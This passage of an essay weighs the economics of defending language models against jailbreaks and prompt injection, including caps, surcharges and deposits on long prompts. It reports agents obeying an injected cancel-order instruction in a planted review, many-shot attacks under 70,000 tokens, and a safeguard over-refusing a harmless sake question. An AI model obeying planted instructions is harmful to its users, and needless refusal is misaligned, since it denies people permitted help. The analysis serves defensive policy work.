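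The company that trains the model may bear hardly any of these losses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that better training would cost the company $1 million and prevent $3 million of losses, and that the company would have borne a tenth of those losses. It would spend $1 million to save $300,000, so it has no financial reason to improve the training, although everyone together would be $2 million better off. The company's share of the losses can be even smaller with jailbreaks, because the victims of a cyberattack may never have dealt with the company whose model helped the attacker.

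Customers and governments can give developers more reason to spend on robustness. FAR.AI suggests that public bodies buy only models that meet a minimum standard of robustness. A developer that fell short would lose sales, even if it bore none of the losses from attacks.

Other parties can sometimes block attacks at lower cost than the developer can. A shopping platform can delete a planted review before any agent reads it, and an agent's builder can require approval for payments. But some low-cost defenses stop working once attackers adapt. In one test, agents running on GPT-5 read a review containing an instruction to cancel an order. They obeyed 56% of the time when the review had a suitably low star rating, but only 19% of the time when the rating was high. A platform could flag reviews whose ratings don't fit their text, but attackers also choose the ratings and can make them fit at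 no cost.

### Caps and prices on long inputs

A provider could limit the length of prompts or charge more for long ones instead of making the model more robust. A length limit can also make modest training much more effective. By the earlier estimate for many-shot prompting, training that raises the starting loss by 10% would stop the attack if prompts were limited to 128,000 tokens, but not in a million-token window.

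That cap would inconvenience honest users every day, because it leaves room for about one research paper instead of eight. Gleave points out that a model is less useful when people have to split their work into small pieces. A long conversation can also help the defender, because someone working on a harmful project finds it hard to hide his purpose over many turns. A cap that forces him to ask narrow, separate questions removes some of the evidence of that purpose.

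A surcharge is less effective against attackers. Providers' surcharges have started at about 200,000 tokens or more, while the attacks that worked on Claude 2.0 and Gemini 3 Flash needed no more than about 70,000. A lower threshold would make the surcharge apply to these attacks, but almost everyone who paid it would not be an attacker. If one in 10,000 prompts of 500,000 tokens were an attack, doubling the input price of Claude Fable 5.2 would cost other users about $40,000 for every extra $4 it cost an attacker.

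Ending the discount for cached text would be worse, because a long agent run could then cost its owner about 20 times as much.

A surcharge on long inputs wouldn't deter attackers who bury injections in long documents, because the victim pays it. A cap on how much of a document the model reads could help, because defences such as MetaSecAlign work much better on short texts. But a cap wouldn't suit a user who wants a whole paper reviewed.

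Making models more robust also makes them less useful to honest users. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, its safeguards classified the question as biology and passed it to a less capable model. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* that defences against injections work largely by suppressing untrusted text, which spoils tasks such as translation and editing that have to preserve it. Ordinary security tests miss this damage because a model that leaves out an injected sentence scores the same as one that translates it faithfully.

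Training methods differ widely in how much they affect honest users. In the comparison of defences on Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE raised the attacker's costs without reducing the share of harmless requests that the model answered in full, whereas STAIR reduced that share sharply. A developer can look for training that spares honest users, but a cap or surcharge on long prompts applies to harmless ones too.

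A provider that still wanted to make long prompts riskier for attackers could require Gleave's $500 deposit only from customers who send such prompts. If each attempt carried a 1% chance of a ban and the loss of the full deposit, a jailbreaker would lose $5 per attempt on average, slightly more than the surcharge in the example above. Honest customers would spend the deposit on ordinary use and lose money only if the provider banned them by mistake. The requirement would still exclude people who can't put down $500, and it would do nothing to stop buried injections, because attackers can plant them without an account.
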